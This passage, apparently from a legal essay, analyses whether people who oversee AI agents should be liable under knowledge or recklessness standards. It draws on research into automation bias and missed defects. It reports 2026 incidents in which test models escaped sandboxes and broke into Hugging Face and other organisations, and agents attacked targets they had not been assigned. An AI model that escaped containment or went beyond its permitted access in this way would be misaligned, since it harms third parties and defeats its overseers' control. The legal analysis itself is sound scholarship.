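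Results in medicine are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reported that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each case. Double screening has also produced mixed results in experiments on rare targets. Rewards may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, they reduced the low-prevalence effect, although rarity still had more influence than rewards.

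### Relying on the machine

An overseer usually sees a machine's judgement before she forms her own, which is another reason she may miss an error. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, in which a person monitors an automated system too little. They attributed both to how people divide their attention. Complacency appeared when people had manual tasks that competed with the automated one. Both problems affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice or training did not eliminate them.

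This weakens a common defence by deployers, that their overseers were experienced and had completed a course. It also suggests that deployers could improve oversight by changing working conditions. Running four agents while answering email is the kind of condition that produces complacency, and a deployer can change it more easily than it can train overseers to resist it.

Doctors who use AI also show automation bias. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians read knee MRI scans for a torn ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors rather than of all diagnoses, so it doesn't show how often the AI misled the clinicians or whether they would have done better without it. Bauer presents the result as an example of a failure that the AI Act's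 oversight article addresses but cannot prevent. Overseers can know about the bias, as the Act is meant to ensure, and still be subject to it.

Over months or years, supervision can also weaken the skill it depends on, as Bainbridge argued in 1983. This is a problem for any standard based on what an experienced person would notice. A programmer who was an expert when she began supervising an agent may have written little code in the three years since. She would then catch less than her job title and years of service suggest.

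Bainbridge's paper presented an argument rather than an experiment, and there is still little direct evidence about people who supervise AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one of 12 regular AI users interviewed said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI generated everything. The study's main experiment supports Bainbridge's argument indirectly, by suggesting that the skill in question matters. Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects in an agent's code, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that a deployer should choose overseers for their knowledge of the work rather than their familiarity with the tool.

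### Checking an AI agent's work

In that experiment, 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that failed the automatic checks in two, and had a "silent" defect that passed them in the other two. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero.

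Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows what happened in each attempt.

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but too generally to expose the defect | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
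| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts, the participant went beyond the compulsory checks, often by rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own work. In five attempts, the participant misread the proof on the screen. An activity log would show all these participants testing and asking questions, much like those who succeeded.

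Participants also rarely knew that they had failed. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer who is sincerely confident is not aware of a risk, so a standard that requires awareness would not cover many failures of this kind. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they found the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others, but they may have spent part of the extra time fixing the defect.

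Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. They did not check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. A visible failure may also have made them more attentive for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 11 later cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

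The tasks were short, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Success rates also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The experiment therefore does not give courts a normal catch rate to apply. It does show that people can put effort into a check, feel sure of the result and still miss the defect.

People do somewhat better when a harmful action arrives as a separate request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's requests as they came up approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done and refused the other 60% or so. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Rarity may explain some of the gap, because Anthropic planted one dangerous command in a session and this experiment used seven overreaching actions.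 The tasks and harms also differed, so the two figures do not measure the same ability.

The experiment also found that people were not better protected when they wrote their own permission rules in advance. In the first sample of 94 participants, the group that wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed requests as they arose, so changing an overseer's task can also make her less effective.

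Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's output cannot reliably catch its errors, so people need to assess its actions while it works. The silent defects support the claim about reviewing output. But watching an agent continuously is difficult because of the vigilance decrement: people's performance on this kind of task declines within half an hour. Short periods of close attention at the riskiest steps would be more realistic.

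### Which failures an overseer can help

Some failures are choices. The backup driver in the Tempe crash, for example, chose to stream a programme. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, treats her distraction as an example of the vigilance decrement, because a person who only has to watch a reliable system will look for stimulation. That helps explain why she was tempted, but streaming was still a choice. A driver who watched the road but reacted late because her mind had wandered could argue much more plausibly that she had reached a human limit.

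Approving requests unread is harder to classify. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew they were skipping checks, and one called it a problem of discipline. Another, describing very busy periods, said "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Both would leave the same record of quick approvals. The law can reasonably expect an overseer to open a request before approving it, since that is within her control at any one moment. But a deployer that sends her hundreds of harmless requests a day can predict that she will stop reading some of them.

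When an overseer reads a request carefully and still misjudges it, the cause is usually a predictable limit on what people can notice. In the worked example, a competent reviewer missed half the harmful requests, so a single miss would be very weak evidence that she had been careless. Evidence given after the event can make such a miss look worse than it was. Of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists who took part in the laboratory session. An expert witness who examines one disastrous request, already knowing that something went wrong, is in a similar position to the radiologists in the laboratory. If the witness says that the danger was obvious, a court should ask whether it would also have been obvious to someone who met it among a thousand harmless requests.

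Deployers can reduce the effect of many of these limits by changing the task. They can schedule breaks, give overseers fewer competing duties, choose people who know the work and use seeded tests that resemble the harms they fear. Htin would make deployers legally responsible for designing oversight around human abilities and for training people in how the system fails. He argues that a regulator who requires people to do what they cannot reliably do is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. This argument is persuasive when the task is nearly impossible, such as asking a doctor to confirm a pattern in an image that only the AI can detect, but less so when people sometimes succeed. An overseer who stops half of all harmful actions is valuable, and the law can require her to try without treating each failure as a breach.

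The way a system records approval also affects how much harm a lapse in attention can do. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised Operator, an agent that uses websites, by watching a playback of its actions, and letting the playback continue counted as approval. An overseer whose attention drifts for ten seconds under this system approves whatever happens in that time. If the agent had to wait for a click before doing anything irreversible, the same lapse would only delay that action.

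## Requiring actual awareness of the harm

Under a standard of actual knowledge, an overseer is at fault only if she actually knew what the agent was doing or was practically certain that the harm would follow. This standard favours overseers more than any other except a rule limited to people who want the harm. An overseer who honestly failed to notice has a complete defence, however careless she was.

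An overseer does not have to know that she is breaking the law. Just Security explains that most ordinary criminal statutes require only that a person act "knowingly". Some statutes, in areas such as copyright and export controls, require a person to act "willfully", which also means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. If a drafter chose "willfully", an overseer who watched an agent copy a protected database could escape liability because she sincerely thought the copying was legal.

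### What the overseer must have known

Suppose the agent in the cloud storage example had already deleted live files twice that month, and the overseer had heard about both incidents. When she approved its next deletion without reading the request, she knew that the agent sometimes deleted live files, but not that it was about to do so again. Whether she is liable depends on how specific her knowledge must be.

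| What she must have known | Who is liable | Who is not |
|---|---|---|
| That this action would delete live records | An overseer who reads the request, understands it and approves it | Anyone who did not read it, including managers who never saw it |
| That the agent was doing this kind of thing | Also an overseer or manager who knows that the agent has been deleting live files and lets it go on deleting | Someone who knows only about unrelated mistakes, such as wrong invoices |
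| That the agent sometimes does harm | Nearly everyone who works with the agent, including an overseer who reads every request | Almost nobody |

The last version would be close to strict liability, because almost every overseer has seen an agent make a mistake. The middle version depends on how broadly the drafter describes the kind of action. If the earlier incidents involved a colleague's slides, the overseer knew about "deleting live files" but not about "deleting live customer records". A drafter who chooses this version should define the kind of action in the text. Otherwise a court will have to define it after the harm, when it is easy to describe earlier incidents in words that also fit the latest one.

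### The 2026 break-ins

Several AI companies faced this problem in 2026. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models in early July with reduced safeguards. The test environment's only link to the internet was through one third-party program. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that program and got out. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and carried out about 17,000 actions there in under two days. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they*, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face probably held the data for ExploitGym, the hacking test they were trying to pass.

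OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. The review found that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected. Meta blamed a similar error when one of its models hacked another company, and Google made a similar disclosure, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story.

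No human at these companies is known to have asked for a break-in or approved one, and there may not have been a person watching. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. OpenAI's staff knew they had reduced the safeguards and set the models a hacking task. But OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is right, nobody there had actual knowledge of the break-in while it was happening.

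### Why the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits badly

The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, is largely about intentional conduct. Cohen and colleagues identify several offences that prosecutors might consider:

- intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information
- accessing one with intent to defraud
- knowingly transmitting code that intentionally causes damage
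- intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage as a result

They suggest that the last offence could apply to a company that removes the safeguards from a capable hacking model and leaves it a route to the internet. But the recklessness standard in that offence applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks in without being asked to.

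The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't close this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court accepted that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused unintended damage. Morris wrote his program to spread and Porsche meant to update the car, so both intended to reach the computers, whether or not they expected the damage. On the evidence so far, OpenAI's staff did not intend to reach Hugging Face.

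Under the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, last updated in May 2022, federal prosecutors may not charge someone with unauthorised access unless the person knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. The policy's suggested evidence includes security measures meant to keep the person out, clear warnings sent to the person, and the person's own statements or behaviour. A password screen helps to prove what a human hacker who got past it knew. But if an agent gets past the screen, the only trace may be a line in a log that nobody has read, which is evidence of what the agent encountered but not of what any human knew.

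This policy is internal guidance, so it gives defendants no rights and does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. That may lead to more investigations, but an executive order cannot remove a statute's requirement that the defendant acted intentionally.

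A warning can supply the missing knowledge. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that access was unauthorised if it continued after a cease-and-desist letter. The Justice Department takes the same view of written notices that defendants "receive and understand". If Hugging Face had written to OpenAI during the attack, and OpenAI's staff had read the letter and left the agents running, knowledge would have been much easier to prove.

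Courts must also decide who accessed a computer when an agent did so on someone's behalf. In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that the judge noted Amazon's cease-and-desist letters to Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit threw out the order in August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the user who gives the agent a task on Amazon's site accesses Amazon's computers, and Perplexity does not. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the question was new and that the court confined its answer to the facts before it. On this reasoning, if an overseer is also the user, the access is hers. The ruling is less useful to a company whose own staff set the agent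 its task, as in OpenAI's test.

Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports of the summer's events, they would read like an indictment. That is probably true, but the substitution adds a person who knew of the wrongdoing, and prosecutors have no such person. An employee who used stolen credentials would know they were stolen, and a court could attribute that knowledge to the company. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, and that an AI system does not have intent in the usual legal sense.

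In a hypothetical from the same analysis, a struggling hospital tells its AI billing agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law. After several months, the agent starts using false codes that inflate the government's bill. The health care fraud statute requires that someone act "knowingly and willfully", but no human did. Staff who failed to catch the false codes would at worst be negligent, which is not enough for a conviction under that statute.

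### Knowing a tendency and knowing an act

Lawyers disagree about whether these problems will continue to protect AI companies. In CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he would not consider a charge under the Act "as the statute exists today". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued that the first company to have such an incident could say it hadn't known an agent might do this, but that after a second, third or fourth, "we can't say that anymore." Kajunju accepted that applying the Act would be complicated, but thought it would fit the law's spirit.

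There is good evidence that OpenAI knew of a tendency for agents to attack targets other than the ones they had been assigned. The ExploitGym paper, published in May 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recorded this behavior. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 "flags", the hidden markers that prove a successful attack, but 90 of them did not count because it had used a different weakness from the assigned one. However, using the wrong weakness within a test is much less serious than breaking into a stranger's computers, and it is arguable whether the two are the same kind of action.

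More relevant evidence comes from a later Slashdot article, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to hack government and university websites. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

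Readers cannot tell from these numbers what anyone knew at a particular moment. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old records, after its models had acted. If an agent broke into four systems in June and its developer discovered all four in August, the developer did not know about the first three when the fourth happened. Anyone applying Kajunju's argument needs to know, for each incident, the date the agent acted and the date a responsible person found out.

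Even with the dates settled, an overseer can know that something happens often without knowing that it is happening now. In the UK tests described earlier, about 8% of runs (10 of 122) led to unsanctioned actions. If each new run carried the same independent risk, an overseer starting one would have good reason to worry but would be far from practically certain of harm. An organisation that started 100 more runs without changing anything would have a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.918^100) of at least one further incident. It could then be practically certain that harm would occur, without knowing which run would cause it.

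This is the best version of Kajunju's argument, and it applies to organisations rather than to individual overseers, but it would cover too much. A government that opens a new motorway is practically certain that someone will eventually die on it, yet we do not say that it knowingly killed them, because the road is worth building and society accepts the risk. The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, but its definition of knowledge has no such limit. If courts treated a known tendency as knowledge, they could no longer ask, as part of the definition, whether the risk was justified.

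An overseer's awareness that an AI agent tends to cause harm is better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge. It comes close to knowledge only when the harm is almost certain in the particular case, for example if a company repeats a test that led to a break-in on nearly every previous attempt and leaves the same route to the internet open.

### Charges and lawsuits up to December 2026

By early December 2026, no prosecutor had announced criminal charges over the break-ins. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should go after people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Prosecutors would then have to prove purpose, which is harder to prove than knowledge. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the Act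 to operators of AI agents.

The first major lawsuit came on 29 September, when the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a state law against "knowingly and without permission" accessing a computer or causing someone else to do so. Because the law covers causing access, it is easier to attribute an agent's conduct to a company. The nonprofit also cites a California law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

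Removing that defence does not by itself prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. This may be why the nonprofit also alleges, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. If documents show that someone at OpenAI saw this before the attack ended and did nothing, the company may be liable even under a demanding standard.

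California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes only civil claims and uses "knowingly" differently. It accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, not of knowingly attacking Hugging Face. That knowledge is much easier to prove, because a company usually knows which safeguards it has switched off. Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and foreseeability is an objective test.

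In the complaint, Bonta alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. A standard of actual knowledge would excuse staff who missed the signs, but it might not excuse staff who saw and ignored them, because they may have known what was going on. Under a standard of reasonable care, OpenAI could be at fault either way. No court had ruled on these allegations by early December.

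### Reasons to require actual knowledge

The main argument for this standard is that people deserve punishment only for wrongs they choose. An overseer who knows that an agent is about to destroy a customer's records can refuse, so approving is a choice to do harm. An overseer who does not know this has made a different and usually lesser mistake. The Mondaq analysis cites US rulings that due process generally forbids imprisoning someone without proof of personal blame, and that a "responsible relation" to the wrongdoer is not enough.

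An actual-knowledge standard also gives overseers fair warning. An overseer can tell when she is about to break the rule, because by definition she knows the facts. She can be less sure that she has met a standard of reasonable care, because a court will decide what was reasonable later, when it knows how things turned out. This matters a great deal in a job where even a competent person misses many harmful requests.

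Finally, people may be more willing to become overseers if an honest mistake cannot lead to prison, though there is little direct evidence of this for overseers of AI agents. Pay, insurance and an employer's promise to cover legal costs might matter just as much.

These arguments are strongest for imprisonment and much weaker for compensation. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, gave ABC News the analogy of a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner is responsible for what the tiger does, despite not intending it, because the owner knew what the tiger could do. The law on animals has long worked in a similar way. An owner who knew that a dog was dangerous could have to pay for a bite without knowing that the dog was about to attack. Knowing about an AI agent's dangerous tendency can therefore be a fair reason to make its deployer pay,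 even where it would be a poor reason to jail an overseer.

### When the overseer chooses not to look

The main objection to requiring actual knowledge is that it protects overseers who do not look. An overseer who reads every request will eventually learn of something harmful and have to deal with it, which they could avoid by approving everything unread. The standard therefore gives people a reason to stay ignorant, and in experiments some people do avoid learning whom their choices will hurt.

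Courts partly address this problem through the doctrine of wilful blindness. The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). SEB had patented a deep fryer with an outside that stayed cool. Pentalpha, a rival manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He found no infringement. When SEB sued Pentalpha for encouraging others to infringe its patent, Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known the patent existed.

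The Court held that this kind of liability required knowledge, but that wilful blindness would suffice. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha's president was an inventor with US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lacked US markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to create "plausible deniability".

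The lower court had used a looser test, which required only that Pentalpha had been deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected this test because a "known risk" is less than a high probability, and indifference involves no active effort to avoid the truth. It wanted wilful blindness to remain narrower than recklessness. Although this was a civil case, the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the ruling could apply to all federal crimes that require knowledge.

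Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that "Willful blindness is not knowledge", because a person can think something is probably true and still conclude that it is not. He also doubted that someone who avoids the truth is always as blameworthy as someone who knows it, and thought legislatures should decide that question. In his view, juries could already infer actual knowledge from suspicious behaviour. For example, if an overseer deleted a warning seconds before approving a request, a jury might conclude that she had read it.

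Wilful blindness would cover some overseers. It would cover a manager who hears from an engineer that an agent is almost certainly inside another company's network, believes this is probably true, and orders staff not to open the logs to avoid confirming it. It would also cover an overseer who is warned by a colleague that the next request will wipe the live database, and who hides the details before clicking "approve" so that she can later deny having seen them.

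The bored overseer escapes liability because she does not believe that harm is highly probable. After sixty harmless requests, she expects the next one to be harmless too. Even if she knew that 1% of requests were harmful, as in the earlier example, approving one unread would be taking a risk rather than avoiding a fact she believed to be true.

The overloaded overseer has a further defence, because she leaves requests unread for lack of time, not to stay ignorant. A prosecutor might reply that skipping a request is itself deliberate. Earlier appeals court decisions that the Supreme Court cited give this some support, including one that counted an intentional failure to investigate as a deliberate act. But that decision also required the defendant to have facts suggesting that crime was particularly likely. A long queue does not suggest this, so this overseer would normally escape liability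 as well.

A drafter could drop the requirement of deliberate avoidance, as the Model Penal Code does. The standard would then cover an overseer who strongly suspects that a request is dangerous and approves it anyway, but it still would not cover one who has stopped reading requests and so suspects nothing.

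## Recklessness: consciously disregarding a risk

An overseer can be reckless even if she thinks a request is probably harmless, as long as she is aware of a serious risk. Recklessness does not normally cover an overseer who never thinks of the danger, although English courts tried for two decades to extend it to such people.

### The four parts of the definition

To prove recklessness under the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor must show that the defendant was aware of a risk, that the risk was substantial, that taking it was unjustified, and that disregarding it was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. The overseer who approved the deletion of customer records after sixty harmless requests could contest all four points.

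Awareness of the risk is likely to be the hardest element to prove. She knew she had not read the request, but that does not show she knew it might be dangerous. She may have clicked "approve" out of habit, without thinking about risk. If she thought "I ought to check this one" and clicked anyway, she was aware of a risk, but there may be no evidence of that thought.

Whether a risk is substantial depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) quotes an example from the Colorado Supreme Court in *People v. Hall* (2000). If someone puts one bullet in a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger, the chance of death is only about one in six, but the risk is substantial. A high chance of a very minor harm probably isn't a substantial risk. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance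 of deleting a draft memo would not be substantial, but the same chance of wiping a hospital's medication records might be.

A good reason can justify even a large risk. The Code's official commentary gives the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill a patient who has no safer option. An overseer who doesn't read a request is usually trying to save time. That may be a good enough reason if the agent can only change files in a test folder, but saving a minute would rarely justify risking the permanent loss of other people's records. The commentary adds that a smaller risk might be enough for recklessness if the person had no excuse for taking it. An overseer who skipped requests to watch a film could therefore be reckless even if one who skipped them to deal with an emergency would not be.

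The requirement of a gross deviation protects people who make ordinary mistakes. It also makes workplace habits relevant. If the overseer's colleagues and managers all approved requests without reading them, a jury might doubt that her conduct deviated grossly from the norm, although a whole team can be reckless. The case against her would be stronger if her employer had told her to read every deletion request and given her time to do it.

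These are judgements of degree. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law based on the Code, accepts that no definition can specify precisely which risks a person may not ignore. Rules for a particular workplace can be more precise than a criminal code, for example by listing the actions that an overseer must never approve without reading.

### Which risk the overseer must have in mind

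Suppose an overseer knows that about one request in 1,000 is harmful, and she approves 100 requests a day without reading them. Over 20 working days she approves 2,000 requests, and the chance that at least one is harmful is about 86% (1 − 0.999^2,000). She may honestly say that she saw no substantial risk in the request that did the damage, because the chance that any particular request is harmful is only 0.1%, but she could hardly say that she saw no substantial risk in routinely approving requests unread.

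The Code, as UMKC School of Law reproduces it, refers to a risk that harm "will result from his conduct", but does not specify whether an overseer's conduct is each click or the whole month of clicking. There is a good argument for counting the whole month, because she made one decision, to stop reading, and then acted on it 2,000 times. If a court examined each click separately, she could create a large risk through many small ones and never be reckless.

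Judging an overseer by the total risk from a month of approvals need not make careful overseers reckless. Almost any job creates a large risk of harm if someone does it for long enough, and even an overseer who reads every request carefully will eventually miss a harmful one, as she may know. But recklessness, unlike knowledge, covers only unjustifiable risks, and she can argue that she was doing the job as well as a person can. A drafter who wants to count the month's total risk should say that the standard applies to a practice of approving requests unread as well as to each approval.

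The standard must also specify what kind of harm the overseer must have had in mind. Some legal theorists use the term "opaque recklessness" for cases where someone senses that what she is doing is unsafe without thinking about what might go wrong. An overseer clicking through a queue might think "this can't be a good idea" but never think of customer records. The Code's definition does not clearly cover her, because it refers to the risk of a particular result or circumstance. A rule that required awareness of a risk of "serious harm to other people's data, property or safety" would come closer to covering her.

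### England's objective test and its abolition

English courts have tried both a test of recklessness that requires awareness of the risk and one that does not. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), the defendant tore a gas meter from a wall to steal the money in it, and gas leaked into the house next door and partly asphyxiated a woman. The trial judge told the jury that "maliciously", the word in the statute, meant "wickedly". The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction because the judge should have asked the jury to consider whether Cunningham had foreseen that kind of harm and gone ahead anyway.

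In *R v Caldwell* (1981), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, adopted a different test for criminal damage. Caldwell had got drunk and set fire to the hotel where he worked. He said he had been too drunk to think about the danger to the guests. Lord Diplock held that a person who created an obvious risk was reckless if he recognised it and carried on, or if he gave it no thought. Lord Diplock considered both states of mind equally blameworthy, and doubted that a jury could tell them apart when only the defendant knew what he had been thinking.

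Both reasons could apply to an overseer who approves requests out of habit. She may be as much to blame as a colleague who briefly worries and then approves, and a log of approvals will not show which of them worried. However, *Recklessness Redefined*, which the *Cambridge Law Journal* published soon after the ruling, called *Caldwell*, taken at face value, a "slap-happy repudiation" of the concept of recklessness that earlier courts had carefully developed.

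*Elliott v C* (1983) showed how harsh the new test could be. A 14-year-old girl with learning difficulties, who had been out all night without sleep, poured white spirit on the floor of a garden shed and lit it, destroying the shed. The magistrates acquitted her because the risk would not have been obvious to her even if she had thought about it. The High Court held that this was irrelevant, since the risk would have been obvious to a reasonably prudent person.

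E-Law Resources' *Mens rea* lists other criticisms of the *Caldwell* test. The *Cunningham* test still applied to offences against people, so the law protected property more than people. It was also unclear whether *Caldwell* covered someone who considered whether there was a risk and wrongly concluded there was none. If it did not, an overseer who read a request and wrongly concluded it posed no risk would escape liability, while one who approved it without thinking about the risk would not.

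The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* in *R v G* (2003). According to E-Law Resources' *R v G & R [2003] 3 WLR House of Lords*, two boys aged 11 and 12 had lit newspapers behind a shop and left them under a wheelie bin, assuming the fire would burn out. It spread to the shop and caused more than £1 million of damage. The trial judge had to direct the jury under *Caldwell*, and the jury convicted the boys. Since *R v G*, a person accused of criminal damage is reckless only if he was aware of a risk and it was unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances he knew about. Unlike the Model Penal Code, the English test does not require the risk to be substantial.

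Lord Bingham supported the change partly because he thought a conviction for serious crime should depend on a blameworthy state of mind. Someone who genuinely fails to see a risk, he thought, may be stupid or unimaginative without deserving punishment. He also thought *Caldwell* had led to obvious unfairness, as LawTeacher's *R v G recklessness* notes. He pointed to criticism of the decision from judges and scholars, and concluded that the majority in *Caldwell* had misunderstood what Parliament meant by "reckless". But he accepted that deliberately closing one's mind to a risk could be as culpable as knowingly taking it.

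The unfairness argument is weaker for most overseers than it was for these children, because a trained adult whose job is to spot dangerous requests can usually appreciate the danger if she reads them. The argument is much stronger for an overseer whose employer has put her in charge of work she does not understand, because she may not see a risk that is obvious to an expert. Lord Bingham's first reason applies to both kinds of overseer, at least where they face conviction for a serious crime.

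Some jurisdictions still use an objective version of recklessness. In Massachusetts, for example, "wanton and reckless" conduct can include conduct whose danger an ordinary person would have realised (Mott and Solomon, *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, 2026). Another option is to treat thoughtlessness as a separate category. *The unresolved problem of recklessness* discusses a proposed definition of "heedlessness", which covers a person who gives no thought to a risk that would be obvious to any reasonable person, and points out that this is *Caldwell* under another name. Even so, a separate name would let a legislature set a lower penalty for thoughtless overseers and keep "reckless" for those who were aware of the danger.

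### Warnings as evidence of awareness

Prosecutors can often prove awareness by showing that someone warned the defendant. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case, Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs, which killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. Just Security recounts that people had told Knoller the dogs had killed livestock and had advised her to muzzle and train them. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 incidents. Knoller admitted that she was not strong enough to control them, but she kept walking them through the building unmuzzled.

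A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder and two lesser offences, and three courts then disagreed about what she must have known to be guilty of murder. The trial judge thought she must have known that her conduct carried a high probability of death, and ordered a new trial on that charge. The Court of Appeal thought it was enough that she had consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury. The California Supreme Court took a position between these. She had to be aware that her conduct endangered someone's life, but she did not have to know that the dogs would attack that day. Murder requires more than ordinary recklessness, but the case illustrates how warnings can prove that a person was aware of a danger.

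Ford's 1980 acquittal shows that warnings may not be enough to prove recklessness. Indiana prosecutors charged the company with reckless homicide after a fuel tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people. They argued that Ford's executives knew about a dangerous flaw in the car's design and disregarded it to save money. Just Security concludes that the jury did not think Ford's knowledge and inaction amounted to criminal recklessness. But an acquittal does not show which part of the case the jurors doubted. They may have accepted that Ford knew of the risk, but not that its response was a gross deviation.

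The two cases differ in ways that matter for AI agents. Knoller had received the warnings herself and could have bought a muzzle. In a large company, different people may know different parts of the problem, and every car involves some compromise between safety and cost. An overseer is like Knoller if a colleague tells her that the agent has deleted live files twice this month and she keeps approving its deletions without checking them. A deployer that decides how much to spend on safeguards is more like Ford.

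A warning such as "this command will erase 40,000 live customer records" is good evidence that the overseer was aware of the risk, if she opened it. A warning that "this action may be dangerous" proves very little if the software attaches it to every request, because she has already seen it on hundreds of harmless ones.

### Blame for an earlier choice

A person who is unaware of a danger when the harm happens may have been aware of it earlier. Emil Decina knew he was prone to epileptic seizures but drove alone through Buffalo, New York, in 1955. He had a seizure, lost control of the car and killed four children. New York's highest court held in *People v. Decina* (1956) that he could still face a charge of driving recklessly or with culpable negligence, because he had chosen to drive knowing that he might lose control.

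The same reasoning could apply to an overseer who accepts more work than she can do. If she has 400 requests to review in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. If a careful reading takes three minutes, she can read only 160. By the afternoon she may be approving requests without thinking of danger, but she could have done this calculation in the morning. On this view, she was reckless when she took on the queue, knowing that she would have to approve most of it unread and that some requests could do serious harm.

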